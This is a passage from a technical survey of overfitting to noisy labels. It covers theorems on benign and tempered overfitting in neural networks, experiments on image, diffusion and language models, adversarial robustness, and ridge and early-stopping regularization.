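1. The starting weights are small, so the network's outputs are close to zero and all examples pull on the weights about equally.
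2. All n examples contain u, so they all increase g. Only example i increases rᵢ.
3. The activation function is steeper for larger responses, so both kinds of growth accelerate. Learning the signal takes a time proportional to 1/‖u‖^q, and memorizing the noise takes a time proportional to n/(ν√d)^q.
4. Whichever process finishes first brings the loss down. The pull on the weights then fades, and the slower process stays near its starting level.

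Let S = ‖u‖/(ν√d) be the ratio of the signal's length to the typical length of the noise. Comparing the two times in step 3 shows that the outcome depends on n·S^q. If n·S^q is large, the network learns the signal and its test loss becomes small. If n·S^q is small, the network memorizes the noise, and its training loss becomes equally small but its test loss does not shrink. With q = 3 and n = 1,000 examples, the threshold is about S = 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors. For this q, the theorem also requires d to exceed n⁴m⁴, where m is the number of filters.

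The labels in this model are all correct, and in the harmless case the network does not memorize the noise. The theorem shows that gradient descent can avoid a bad exact fit, but it does not cover fits to wrong labels.

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, added flipped labels and used the ordinary ReLU function. The ReLU has the same slope for every positive response, so neither process accelerates past the other. A filter that responds to an example's noise also keeps responding to it throughout training. As a result, g grows in proportion to the sum of the positive noise coefficients, at a ratio of about S². Flipped examples push g down, but the losses stay balanced, as in the proof by Frei and colleagues, so g keeps growing if f is small.

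By the end of training, the network has memorized every example, so each rᵢ is about 1 up to logarithmic factors, and g is about nS². On a new input, the n memorized noise vectors contribute random amounts that add up to about √(n/d). The signal outweighs them if nS² is much larger than √(n/d), or equivalently, if n‖u‖⁴ is much larger than ν⁴d. Kou and colleagues prove that above this threshold, the test error exceeds f by at most exp(−n‖u‖⁴/(Cν⁴d)). If n‖u‖⁴ is below ν⁴d by a constant factor, the test error is at least f + 0.1. With ν = 1, n‖u‖⁴/d is also the quantity in the bound by Frei and colleagues.

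They tested this with 20 training examples, a 10% chance of flipping each label, and ν = 1. For ‖u‖ = 5 and d = 100, the training loss went to zero while the test error reached 10%, the Bayes risk. The theorem requires d to exceed constant multiples of n² and n‖u‖². Here n² = 400 and n‖u‖² = 500, so the theorem's dimension conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

### Networks with low-dimensional inputs

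Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, varied the dimension on a trivial task in which the correct label is always +1 and each training label is flipped with probability f. Gradient descent on the logistic loss drives a two-layer ReLU network toward a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem, which seeks the smallest weights that classify every training example with a margin of at least 1.

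With inputs spread uniformly over an interval, every such stationary point is tempered. For large n, the error against the correct labels lies between a constant times f⁵ and a constant times √f. If the stationary point is a local minimum, the error is proportional to f. Around an isolated flipped label, the output of a network at a local minimum runs in a straight line from −1 at that point to +1 at the next point on either side. It crosses zero halfway, so the network misclassifies half of each gap. Increasing n shrinks the gaps but adds flipped labels in proportion, so the total error stays about the same.

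On a high-dimensional sphere, overfitting becomes benign when d exceeds n² times logarithmic factors, f is small and the weights are not much larger than the smallest that fit the data exactly. The hidden units in this network have bias terms, constants that do not depend on the input. The exact fit with the smallest weights uses these to output a positive constant everywhere and memorizes the few flipped examples one by one. A new input is nearly perpendicular to all the training inputs, so the memorized exceptions do not affect it. But without bias terms, a network with two hidden units is wrong on at least half of all inputs if it fits even one flipped label.

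They also trained networks on 500 or 2,000 examples in intermediate dimensions. As d grew relative to n, the error against the correct labels fell gradually from roughly f to nearly zero, except when f was close to one half. Networks with 50 and 3,000 hidden units gave almost the same results.

Overfitting does more harm in one-dimensional regression. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) studies the ReLU network with the smallest weights that fits every noisy label. Joining neighboring training points with straight lines would give tempered overfitting, as the Laplace kernel does. The smallest-weight network uses fewer linear pieces. Where the joined lines keep bending in the same direction, it extends a line past the data until it meets the next one, which produces spikes above and below the training labels.

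With high probability, the average absolute error of this network stays within a constant factor of the best possible. The average squared error goes to infinity with n, so the fit is tempered under absolute error but catastrophic under squared error.

A rough count explains the difference. A tall spike needs steep lines on both sides, and a line is steep only if it joins two training points with unusually close inputs. The chance that a given pair is h times closer than usual is about 1/h, and a spike needs a close pair on each side, so spikes taller than h cover about 1/h² of the interval. The average height is therefore finite, but the average squared height grows without limit, roughly as ln n. Joshi and colleagues prove that with evenly spaced inputs, where no two points are unusually close, overfitting is tempered under both losses. Spike height does not affect classification error,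 which is consistent with the tempered result of Kornowski and colleagues.

Other rules for choosing an exact fit also lead to tempered overfitting. Manoj and Srebro proved this in 2023 for the shortest computer program that reproduces the training labels. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves it for the smallest network that fits the data and for a typical network that does.

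A counting argument shows why a predictor that fits noisy labels can still have limited test error. A predictor with test error e matches n independent noisy labels with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, and at most 2ᴮ predictors have a description of B bits. If 2ᴮ(1 − e)ⁿ is tiny, then probably no such predictor with test error e or more fits the data. Specifying which share f of the labels is wrong takes about nH(f) bits, where H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f). If a predictor with a description of that length fits the data, the one with the shortest description that fits has a test error of at most about 1 − 2^(−H(f)). With 5% of labels flipped, this bound is 18%, compared with a Bayes risk of 5%.

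### Nearly orthogonal training inputs

All the proofs that trained networks can fit flipped labels without harming test accuracy use nearly perpendicular training inputs, which let the network fit each example's label along a separate direction. The inner product of two random inputs in d dimensions is about 1/√d of their squared length. Each of the n training examples has n − 1 others that could interfere with it, so the worst-case total is about n/√d, which is below 1 only if d exceeds n². The proofs by Chatterji and Long, Frei and colleagues, Kou and colleagues, and Kornowski and colleagues all require this up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, n² is 2.5 billion and d is 3,072. MNIST is even further from meeting the condition.

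The theorems also cover only simple settings. The best classifier is linear in the models with a signal vector and constant in the one used by Kornowski and colleagues. The share of flipped labels must be below an unspecified constant, and all the networks have only two layers. Frei and colleagues expect the balancing of losses to carry over to nonlinear targets when d is much larger than n, but they expect the test error to be much harder to bound.

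These proofs leave open whether overfitting can be benign when a network has enough parameters to fit the data but the number of training examples n exceeds the input dimension d, as in most image datasets. Experiments by Kornowski and colleagues suggest that overfitting becomes tempered as d falls relative to n, at least for small networks and a constant target.

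## What fitting wrong labels costs in practice

Mallinar and colleagues measured how much fitting wrong labels raises networks' test error as the training set grows and the input dimension stays fixed. The proofs for trained networks do not settle this case.

### Noise profiles of image networks

Their main tool is the noise profile, which plots test error in the limit of infinite training data against the amount of label noise. For a classifier, they flipped a share f of the training labels, trained the network until it fitted all of them, and measured its error on test images with clean labels. They repeated this with larger and larger training sets to estimate the limit. If overfitting is benign, the limiting error is the lowest attainable at every f below one half. If it is catastrophic, the limiting error equals that of random guessing as soon as f is positive. If it is tempered, the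 limiting error rises gradually with f.

Mallinar and colleagues' main network was a Wide ResNet 28×10, which has 28 layers, each ten times wider than in the basic design. They trained it for 60 epochs without weight decay or dropout so that it would fit even very noisy labels.

| Task | Network | Trained to fit every label | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animals against vehicles | Wide ResNet | tempered | not reported |
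| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Wide ResNet | tempered | not reported |
| House numbers, 0 against 1 | Wide ResNet | tempered | nearly benign |
| MNIST, even against odd | three layers of 1,024 units | tempered | nearly benign |
| Constant function, inputs on a sphere in ten dimensions | three layers of 1,024 units | tempered | not reported |
| CINIC-10 (images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet) | VGG-19, a 19-layer network | tempered, one run | not reported |

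The constant function is the simplest possible task, since the correct label is always +1. With up to 360,000 training examples, the network did not learn it when even a few labels were wrong. This agrees with experiments by Kornowski and colleagues, where overfitting on a similar task became benign only when the dimension was large relative to the number of examples.

In all the classification tasks, the profile seemed to approach a straight line with slope one. A network that has fitted 10% flipped labels then misclassifies about 10% of clean test images, and more data does not reduce this error. The nearest-neighbor rule has exactly this profile, since with enough data it copies the label of an almost identical training input. If the same fraction f of test labels is also flipped, the error is 2f(1 − f), which is 18% for f = 0.1, compared with a Bayes risk of 10%. Nakkiran and Bansal described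 the pattern in 2020, and Mallinar and colleagues consider its cause an open theoretical question.

Not every perfect fit raises test error this much at realistic sample sizes. The Laplacian kernel of Belkin, Ma and Mandal fitted MNIST training data with about 9% wrong labels and lost only a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy. In kernel regression, the harm is also proportional to the noise, but the constant is usually below one. Mallinar and colleagues suggest that this is an important difference between regression and classification.

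The paper lists several limits. The network results are purely empirical, all the datasets are of moderate size, and networks that fit their labels may overfit benignly or catastrophically on some tasks. The experiments also do not separate the effect of input dimension from other differences between tasks.

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* has since filled part of the gap with a theory of tempered overfitting in networks of many layers whose weights take only two values. The theory does not require the input dimension to be very high or very low, but it does not show that gradient descent leads to tempered overfitting.

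In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) tested how wrong labels affect a network's hidden layers. They trained ten copies of a one-hidden-layer network on MNIST and ten of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, each from different starting weights. To compare a layer in two copies, they found each test image's nearest neighbor in the first copy's layer and checked how near that neighbor was in the second's. Past the interpolation threshold, the copies' hidden layers agreed almost completely at every noise level. With moderate noise, these layers also carried nearly the same information as hidden layers trained on correct labels.

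With noisy labels, the final class scores differed between copies however wide the network was, even though all the copies had fitted the same labels. In these networks, moderate noise therefore does most of its harm in the last step, from features to class scores. Completely random labels, however, damaged the hidden layers, which then carried less information than layers with untrained random weights.

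### Stopping before the network fits the wrong labels

Whether the network in the MNIST experiment overfitted depended only on how long it trained. After one epoch, its error on clean digits approached zero as the training set grew, even with many flipped labels. When the same network trained until it fitted every training label, the error it approached increased with the fraction of flipped labels.

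For the house-number images, Mallinar and colleagues chose the stopping time by cross-validation, training on half the data and checking the error on the other half. This method can work even if some validation labels are wrong. If a random share f of them is wrong, with f below 1/2, a two-class model with true error e has a measured error of f + (1 − 2f)e, which is lowest where e is lowest.

In one experiment, a network with four hidden layers of about 500 units was trained on a regression task. The inputs lay on a sphere in five dimensions, and every label was 1 plus standard normal noise, so the Bayes risk, the lowest expected error any function of the inputs can achieve on fresh labels, was 1. Training and test error fell together at first, and the test error came close to 1. Once the training error went below 1, the network had to be fitting noise, and the test error began to rise. It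 ended above 1, at a level that did not depend on the size of the training set.

A network whose training stops early does not fit all its labels, so its low test error is not benign overfitting in the sense of the theorems. The low error does show that a network large enough to memorize every label can learn the true function first, so stopping in time is a practical remedy for wrong labels. For wide networks, early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty.

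### ImageNet and the effect of width

Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200. They call overfitting benign if validation performance does not drop as the model fits more of its training data. This definition compares the last epoch with the best one and does not involve the Bayes risk. By this standard, the CIFAR-10 network overfitted benignly but the ImageNet network did not. The ImageNet network's validation loss was lowest in the middle of training and then rose.

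Label errors are a suspected cause of the rising test loss on ImageNet, where many pictures have a wrong label or could reasonably have several. The network also has only about ten parameters per training image, which leaves it less room to fit wrong labels without harming its other predictions. The rising loss is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because loss can rise while the error rate stays flat.

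Their theorem supports the label-error explanation for a linear classifier. The data come from two Gaussian clusters, and the ratio γ = p/n stays fixed as n grows. With correct labels, the classifier that training converges to has an error that goes to zero. If a share f of the labels is wrong, its error on clean labels does not go to zero, and for large γ it is at least

(f/(cγ)) · exp(−cγ/f)

for some constant c. Stopping at the right moment during the first pass through the data brings the error back to zero in the limit. The lower bound shrinks very quickly as γ grows, so it does not contradict the theorems on benign overfitting, which let p grow faster than n.

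Wen and colleagues then tested the same predictions on networks by flipping 10% to 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels. Validation accuracy rose and then fell as ResNet-18 trained, and it fell more steeply when more labels were flipped. With 20% of the labels flipped, they also varied the width of a 16-layer network up to fourfold. The best accuracy during training hardly depended on width, but the accuracy at the end of training rose with it. Widening the network thus reduced the accuracy lost by training too long, but it was no better than stopping in time.

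### Diffusion models: variance falls and bias grows

Diffusion models, which generate images, overfit in a way that none of these classifiers do, although their training might lead one to expect a second descent and benign overfitting. Developers add Gaussian noise to an image and train a network to predict that noise from the noisy image. This is least-squares regression at many noise levels, with the added noise as a label that the input only partly determines.

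Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, tested this with U-Nets, the image networks commonly used for diffusion. They trained networks of 29,000 to 240 million parameters for two million steps on 512 to 8,192 small grayscale photographs of faces, each paired with a fixed number m of noise draws. They also calculated the curves exactly for a random-feature model.

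Test loss fell as the models grew, rose to a peak where the training loss reached zero, then fell again to a plateau above its first minimum. The plateau was highest at the lowest noise levels. After the peak the variance fell, as in ordinary regression, but the bias, which had started to grow before the peak, stayed high in the largest models.

A network that predicts the noise in its training images perfectly will reproduce those images when it generates new ones. Suppose the true distribution is a standard normal, the training set consists of the numbers −1 and 1, and the added noise has variance 0.01. For a noisy value of 0.5, the best estimate of the original is about 0.5 under the true distribution. If the original must be one of the two training numbers, the best estimate is 1, because −1 is much too far away. A network that predicts the noise correctly for every training number and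 every noise draw gives the second estimate, so at low noise it pulls each input toward the nearest training example.

This function changes with the training set, which causes the remaining variance. Averaging over training sets does not correct it, because the training image nearest to a new face is a different face, and the average of many such faces is not the new one. This leaves a bias that no increase in model size can remove. According to Urfin and colleagues, training still tends toward the smoothest available solution, as it does in regression, but here that solution is close to memorization.

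In the random-feature model with p hidden units, n training images and m noise draws per image, the test loss peaks at p = nm, where the number of trained weights equals the number of values to fit. The loss starts to rise near p = n, whatever the value of m. With one draw per image, this is ordinary regression, and the loss after the peak falls below its first minimum. With two draws, overfitting already does visible harm. Real training draws new noise each time it uses an image, so m is about the number of epochs, often around 2,000. The peak is then far beyond any practical model size, and real models that overfit are on the rising part of the curve before it.

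When Urfin and colleagues stopped training each U-Net at its best point, test loss still fell steadily with size, and a large network stopped early beat every smaller one trained to the end. A separate measure of image quality still showed a peak, however. The experiments cover one dataset and models much smaller than commercial ones, but the conclusion has theoretical support. In 2026, Farghly and colleagues proved that diffusion models in general cannot both overfit and generalize well unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension.

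### Whether language models fit their training data at all

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Many continuations are usually possible, so text contains something like label noise. To interpolate its training text, a model would have to predict every token with certainty. A large model cannot do this if the text contains much more information than its parameters can store.

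*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured that limit. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained transformers, the usual architecture of language models, on sequences of 64 random tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so there was no pattern to learn. Each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704 bits. A model that gives a token probability q needs −log₂ q bits to encode it, so the amount memorized is the total information in the dataset minus the bits the trained model needs to encode it.

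The models memorized small datasets completely, but beyond a certain dataset size the amount they memorized stopped growing. A model with 6.86 million parameters leveled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Across model sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

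The figure can differ between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the test on its own transformers and found 0.78 bits per parameter, fitted over six model widths. The paper notes that such tests measure how much a model stored, which may be less than the most it could store.

By either figure, a large model can memorize particular passages during its initial training, especially repeated ones, but not its whole training set. Morris and colleagues cite a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. If memorizing a token takes about two bits beyond what the model could predict anyway, it has room for roughly one token in a thousand.

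A model that sees each passage only once has no separate training error to drive to zero. Its loss on a passage just before the update is a loss on new text and so directly estimates the test loss.

Morris and colleagues also found double descent by changing the amount of data instead of the size of the model. On random sequences and real web text, test loss rose as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They attribute the fall to the model having to use patterns shared by many examples once it can no longer store each one. By this measure, the data used in the initial training of large language models exceed the models' capacity, so theories of perfect fits do not describe them.

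Later training on small curated datasets can be different, because a model could fit every error in them over many passes. Ten thousand answers of 500 tokens each, at two bits per token, contain 10 million bits, about 0.03% of the capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Small changes chosen to cause errors

Test risk averages over typical inputs, so it can be low even when a model makes rare errors that are easy to find. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail. Adversarial error is the share of inputs for which such a change exists within a given distance.

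Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that fitting wrong labels can make this error large for any classifier, linear or not. In a simplified form of the theorem, N balls of radius ρ cover the data, each contains inputs of one class only, and each receives a share 1/N of the examples. The argument has three steps:

1. A training example falls into a given ball and has a flipped label with probability f/N.
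2. The chance that a ball contains no flipped example is therefore at most exp(−fn/N). If n is at least (N/f) ln(N/q), every ball contains one, except with probability q.
3. A classifier that fits its training data gives the wrong answer at each flipped example, and every input in the same ball lies within 2ρ of it. Moving the input there causes an error.

With 1,000 balls, 1% of the labels flipped and q = 0.05, about a million examples are enough to make every input vulnerable, even if the ordinary test error is zero. The assumption is demanding because, in high dimensions, covering realistic images with balls small enough for the change to go unnoticed would probably take far more balls than there are training images. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger version of this result. Its experiments also indicate that the labeling mistakes people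 make harm robustness less than uniformly random ones.

Sanyal and colleagues also measured the effect on neural networks. They made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to one image of a 0 and one of a 1, flipped some of the labels, and trained a four-layer network to zero training error. At one level of Gaussian noise, test error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates while adversarial error jumped. On the full MNIST data, a convolutional network's adversarial error also rose much faster with label noise than its test error did. In the two-image task, successful attacks clustered around mislabeled training examples. They were much rarer early in training, when the network had learned the two classes but not yet the wrong labels, so early stopping helps here too.

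Adversarial training, which trains on inputs already altered to cause errors, avoids some of this memorization. After Sanyal and colleagues gave 15% of the MNIST training digits random labels, an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training digits, 994 of which had random labels. About 8,000 of the random labels were wrong, so the network still fitted most of the wrong labels. Adversarially trained networks also tend to ignore unusual but correctly labeled examples, which they cannot distinguish from mistakes, and then fail on similar test images. Test accuracy on clean images fell from 95.25% to 81.62% under the strongest adversarial training that Sanyal and colleagues report.

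For linear regression, the harm follows from the length of the fitted vector. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, let an adversary move each input by a distance of up to a. The most damaging direction is along β̂ itself, and the adversarial risk is at least

a²‖β̂‖² + the ordinary excess risk

Fitting label noise makes β̂ long. In the earlier example with ten strong directions and a million weak ones, n = 1,000, σ² = 1 and the weak eigenvalues sum to τ = 10. The weights that fit the noise have a squared length of about nσ²/τ = 100, compared with 5 for the true vector. A new input typically has length 4.5. An adversary who moves it by 0.1 raises the risk by at least 1.05, about a hundred times the ordinary excess risk of 0.011. The same move changes the true function's squared error by 0.05.

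At an ordinary new input, the contributions of the million small weights mostly cancel, but the adversary chooses the signs that make them add up. Hao and Zhang prove that when the conditions for benign overfitting hold and σ² is much larger than τ/n, the ordinary excess risk goes to zero while the adversarial risk goes to infinity. Without label noise, the fitted vector is a projection of the true one and cannot be longer than it, so this problem does not arise.

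They also prove a trade-off for ridge regression. Under further conditions on the spectrum and the signal, for every ridge penalty, either the adversarial risk diverges or the ordinary risk exceeds that of the exact fit by an ever larger factor. In the second case, the ordinary risk may still go to zero, but more slowly than that of the exact fit. In the example, a penalty of δ = 90 reduces the squared length of β̂ from about 105 to about 5 and raises the ordinary excess risk from 0.011 to about 0.05.

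These theorems are about linear models. Hao and Zhang extend the first to two-layer networks, but only to very wide ones whose weights barely change during training, which makes the networks behave like linear models. For networks that learn their features, the evidence consists of measurements by Sanyal and colleagues.

### Inputs from a different distribution

Test risk is also defined for new inputs that come from the same source as the training data. Under covariate shift, the inputs come from a different source, but the relation between input and average label stays the same. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) and *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) study this case for linear models.

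The split into strong and weak directions gives a rough estimate of the cost. Let νᵢ be the variance of the new inputs along direction i. The fitted weights do not change, so only the variance of each feature at the new input does. The variance of the prediction becomes approximately

(σ²/n) Σ_{i≤k*} νᵢ/λᵢ + (nσ²/τ²) Σ_{i>k*} λᵢνᵢ

When νᵢ = λᵢ, this is the earlier formula. In the example, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.001. If the new inputs vary a hundred times more in all the weak directions, the second term rises to 0.1, because the weights that absorbed the label noise now affect the predictions more. A least-squares fit on the ten strong features alone would avoid this increase. If instead one strong direction varies a hundred times more, the first term rises to about 0.11, and the error of the ten-feature fit rises by the same amount.

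A shift can also help. If the new inputs do not vary in the weak directions, the second term is zero and the memorized noise does not affect the predictions.

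## Whether regularization beats a perfect fit

A perfect fit can do little harm and still not be the best choice. The theorems on benign overfitting compare the exact fit with the lowest attainable risk, but we can also train a model with a ridge penalty δ. The exact fit is the limit as δ goes to zero. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual approach of computing the models for a range of penalties and picking one by cross-validation.

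Regularization sometimes improves only slightly on an exact fit. In the earlier example with ten strong directions and a million weak ones, the exact fit has an excess risk of about 0.0113, and the best penalty, about 2.5, lowers it to about 0.0112. In other settings the improvement is large.

### Equally scaled inputs

When all features have the same variance, a tuned penalty always wins. Hastie and colleagues show that the best penalty is δ = pσ²/r², and that the excess risk is then, for large n and p,

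σ²[√((1 − γ + c)² + 4γc) − (1 − γ + c)]/(2c), where c = γσ²/r²

With the best penalty, the risk is lower than that of the minimum-norm fit at every γ and every signal-to-noise ratio. The table applies the formula to a problem with 1,000 features, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, where the best penalty is 200 at every sample size.

| Training examples | Excess risk, no penalty | Excess risk, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
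| 100 | 4.61 | 4.59 |
| 500 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 800 | 5.00 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 1.79 |
| 1,250 | 4.00 | 1.38 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The penalty matters most near the threshold. With ten features per example it hardly matters, because neither model learns much.

A Bayesian argument explains the result. Suppose the true coefficients are independent and normal with mean zero and variance r²/p, and the noise is also normal. The best possible estimate of the coefficients is then their average given the data, which is ridge regression with δ = pσ²/r². Assuming instead that the labels contain no noise gives the minimum-norm fit.

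The last column falls steadily by the same argument, because extra data cannot hurt an optimal predictor on average. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved this in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2021) for ridge regression with equally scaled Gaussian inputs at any finite n and p. They also proved a similar result for growing models, and found that tuned penalties reduced or removed the peak in random-feature models and convolutional networks. The double-descent peak therefore largely results from too small a penalty.

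Tuning the ridge penalty also changes which model size is best. When the model leaves out some relevant features, Hastie and colleagues find that tuned ridge has its lowest risk near γ = 1, where the minimum-norm fit is at its worst.

### Early stopping compared with a penalty

Stopping gradient descent early comes close to tuned ridge regression. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) proved that gradient descent stopped at the best time has at most 1.22 times the risk of optimally tuned ridge. The proof assumes very small steps and averages the risk over true coefficients with no preferred direction.

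The bound comes from comparing the two methods along one direction of the data at a time. Let s be the singular value of X in that direction, and let x = s²/δ, where δ is the best penalty. Ridge leaves an expected squared error in the coefficient of (r²/p)/(1 + x). Gradient descent that runs for a total time t (the number of steps times the step size) learns a fraction 1 − exp(−s²t) of the least-squares coefficient. With t = 1/δ, the ratio of its error to that of ridge is

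(1 + x)[exp(−2x) + (1 − exp(−x))²/x]

The ratio is 1 when x is zero, peaks at about 1.21 near x = 3.3 and returns to 1 as x grows. Since it is at most 1.22 in every direction, it is also at most 1.22 overall. Networks trained on data with wrong labels also did better when training stopped early than when it continued to a perfect fit.

### Penalties that are zero or negative

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2018), in *Optimal ridge penalty for real-world high-dimensional data can be zero or negative*, found data for which a penalty did not help. They predicted ten chemical measurements in the livers of 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, cross-validated error had a clear minimum at a positive penalty. With all the genes, error was lowest at the smallest penalty they tried for five of the ten measurements. For four others, the smallest penalties did almost as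 well as the best one.

This happens because many weak directions in the data together act like a ridge penalty. Kobak and colleagues proved that if you add q columns of random numbers with variance δ/q to any dataset and take the minimum-norm fit, its predictions approach those of ridge regression with penalty δ as q goes to infinity. If the data already contain many weak directions, this built-in penalty can be larger than the best one, and a negative explicit penalty then corrects it.

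In one simulation, 64 examples had 1,000 correlated features. One direction had variance 101, and the other 999 had variance 1. The signal lay entirely in the high-variance direction and had ten times the variance of the noise. Expected test risk was lowest at a ridge penalty of −150. The estimate still exists at this penalty because subtracting 150 from the eigenvalues of XXᵀ leaves them all positive.

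The approximate risk formula for kernel regression also applies here and puts the minimum in almost the same place. By that formula, the negative penalty lowers the test risk only from about 1.26σ² to 1.24σ². The best model also doesn't fit the training data perfectly, because the negative penalty makes its predictions overshoot the training labels by about 2% along the strong direction and roughly 10% to 40% along the weak ones.

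### Where the signal has to lie

Hastie and colleagues and Kobak and colleagues reach different conclusions because they assume different things about the true coefficients. In the case where Hastie and colleagues find that a penalty always helps, the coefficients are unrelated to the directions in which the inputs vary most. In Kobak and colleagues' simulation, the coefficients point along the direction in which the inputs vary most.

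The approximate risk formula makes the dependence explicit. Recall that Lᵢ is the share of component i that the fit learns, and that μ sets the dividing line between learned and unlearned directions. Let wᵢ = Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ), which is largest for half-learned directions, and let βᵢ be the true coefficient along direction i. Adding a small penalty lowers both the variance and the learned share of the signal. Differentiating the formula at δ = 0 shows that the penalty reduces the risk if

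Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ > Σ wᵢβᵢ²Lᵢ / (σ²/μ + Σ wᵢβᵢ²)

Both sides are weighted averages of the learned shares, but label noise lowers the right side. If all the βᵢ² are equal and there is no noise, the two sides are equal and the best penalty is zero. Adding any noise makes the best penalty positive. If the coefficients are larger in the high-variance directions, the right side rises, and with little enough noise the best penalty is negative.

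*On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) gives precise conditions for the sign of the best penalty when n and p grow in proportion. The sign depends on how well the coefficients align with the high-variance directions of the data and on the amount of noise.

The alignment arises naturally in the hidden-variable example from Hastie and colleagues. With many features per example, the risk was lowest as the penalty went to zero, even with noisy labels, because the measurement noise already acts as a penalty.

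### Tasks that require near-zero training error

In *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) study kernel and random-feature regression where the eigenvalues and the signal both follow power laws. They describe tasks in this setting on which any model with a substantial training error predicts clearly worse than the best model.

Suppose λᵢ = i^(−a) and the squared coefficient of the true function on component i is i^(−b). Applying the condition above, the exact fit beats every positive penalty when

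(b − 1)/(a − 1) ≥ 1 + σ²/B

where B is the squared error from the part of the signal that the exact fit fails to learn. The signal must therefore fall off faster than the eigenvalues, and the noise must be small compared with B.

In this theory, the training error equals the test risk times (δ/(nμ))². With exponents a = 1.2 and b = 1.4 and no noise, penalizing the model until its training error is a quarter of its test risk raises the test risk by about 20% compared with an exact fit. Penalizing it until its training error is half of its test risk raises the test risk by about 43%. With these exponents, the exact fit remains best as long as σ² is no larger than B.

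B shrinks as the data grow, by a factor of about 2.5 for every tenfold increase in n in this example, so any fixed amount of label noise eventually makes a positive penalty best. The claim that training error must be near zero therefore holds for tasks with little noise relative to what the model has yet to learn. Simon and colleagues found that this is true of standard image-classification tasks, whose datasets have few wrong labels, when they are learned with the neural tangent kernels of convolutional networks.

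### Memorizing rare examples

Another reason to fit every training example is that some examples look like errors but are correct. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) models the data as a mixture of many subtypes, some common and many rare. When a subtype appears only once in the training set, the learner cannot distinguish a rare case from a mistake. Feldman proved that each such example the learner fails to fit raises its expected error by an amount that depends on how common such subtypes tend to be in the underlying data.

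Suppose a population contains 1,000 rare subtypes, each making up one in 10,000 examples. In a training set of 10,000 examples, about 368 of these subtypes will appear exactly once. A learner that ignores single examples and guesses between two classes is wrong half the time on those subtypes, which adds about 1.8 percentage points to its error. A learner that memorizes the single examples and applies each label to its whole subtype adds no error if the labels are correct, and about 0.4 points if 10% of them are wrong.

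This argument assumes that one example's label is a good predictor of the other labels in its subtype. It doesn't justify memorizing a wrong label in a common subtype, where other examples would reveal the mistake. A ridge penalty shrinks the fit along weak directions regardless of the labels, so it cannot distinguish reliable labels from wrong ones.

### Learning a rule and storing its exceptions

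Sometimes the exceptions to a rule are worth storing. A language model should learn that most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed" and also remember that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analyze a simple version of this task. The inputs are d-dimensional Gaussian vectors. With probability 1 − ε, the label is the sign of a fixed linear function, the rule. Otherwise it is a random sign, which the model should store as a fact. The training data are the same as if a share ε/2 of the labels had been flipped, but the model is scored on both its errors on the rule for new inputs and the facts it gets wrong.

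A linear model cannot do both well, because a function close to the rule gets about half the facts wrong. Kernel regression can, if the kernel has the right shape. In high dimensions, only two numbers matter for a kernel K(ρ), where ρ is the normalized inner product of two inputs. The slope A = K′(0) determines how strongly the kernel learns the linear rule, and C = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0) is the built-in penalty that Liang and Rakhlin identified. For squared loss, the best explicit penalty is

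δ = A[π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1] − C, or zero if this is negative

The bracket is the noise-to-signal ratio of the labels for a linear function, so the formula is the earlier rule for equally scaled inputs, minus the penalty the kernel already supplies. If C alone equals the required total, the exact fit stores every fact and has the lowest rule error that kernel regression can reach on this task.

The table gives results from their formulas for a training set with 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per input dimension. The erf and ReLU kernels correspond to infinitely wide networks with those activation functions and a random first layer. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−η(1 − ρ)).

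| Kernel | Rule error, penalty near zero | Rule error, best penalty | Facts lost at best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 22.9% | 20.8% | 24% |
| erf | 22.1% | 20.8% | 17% |
| ReLU | 21.2% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Gaussian, η = 1.2 | 20.8% | 20.8% | 0% |
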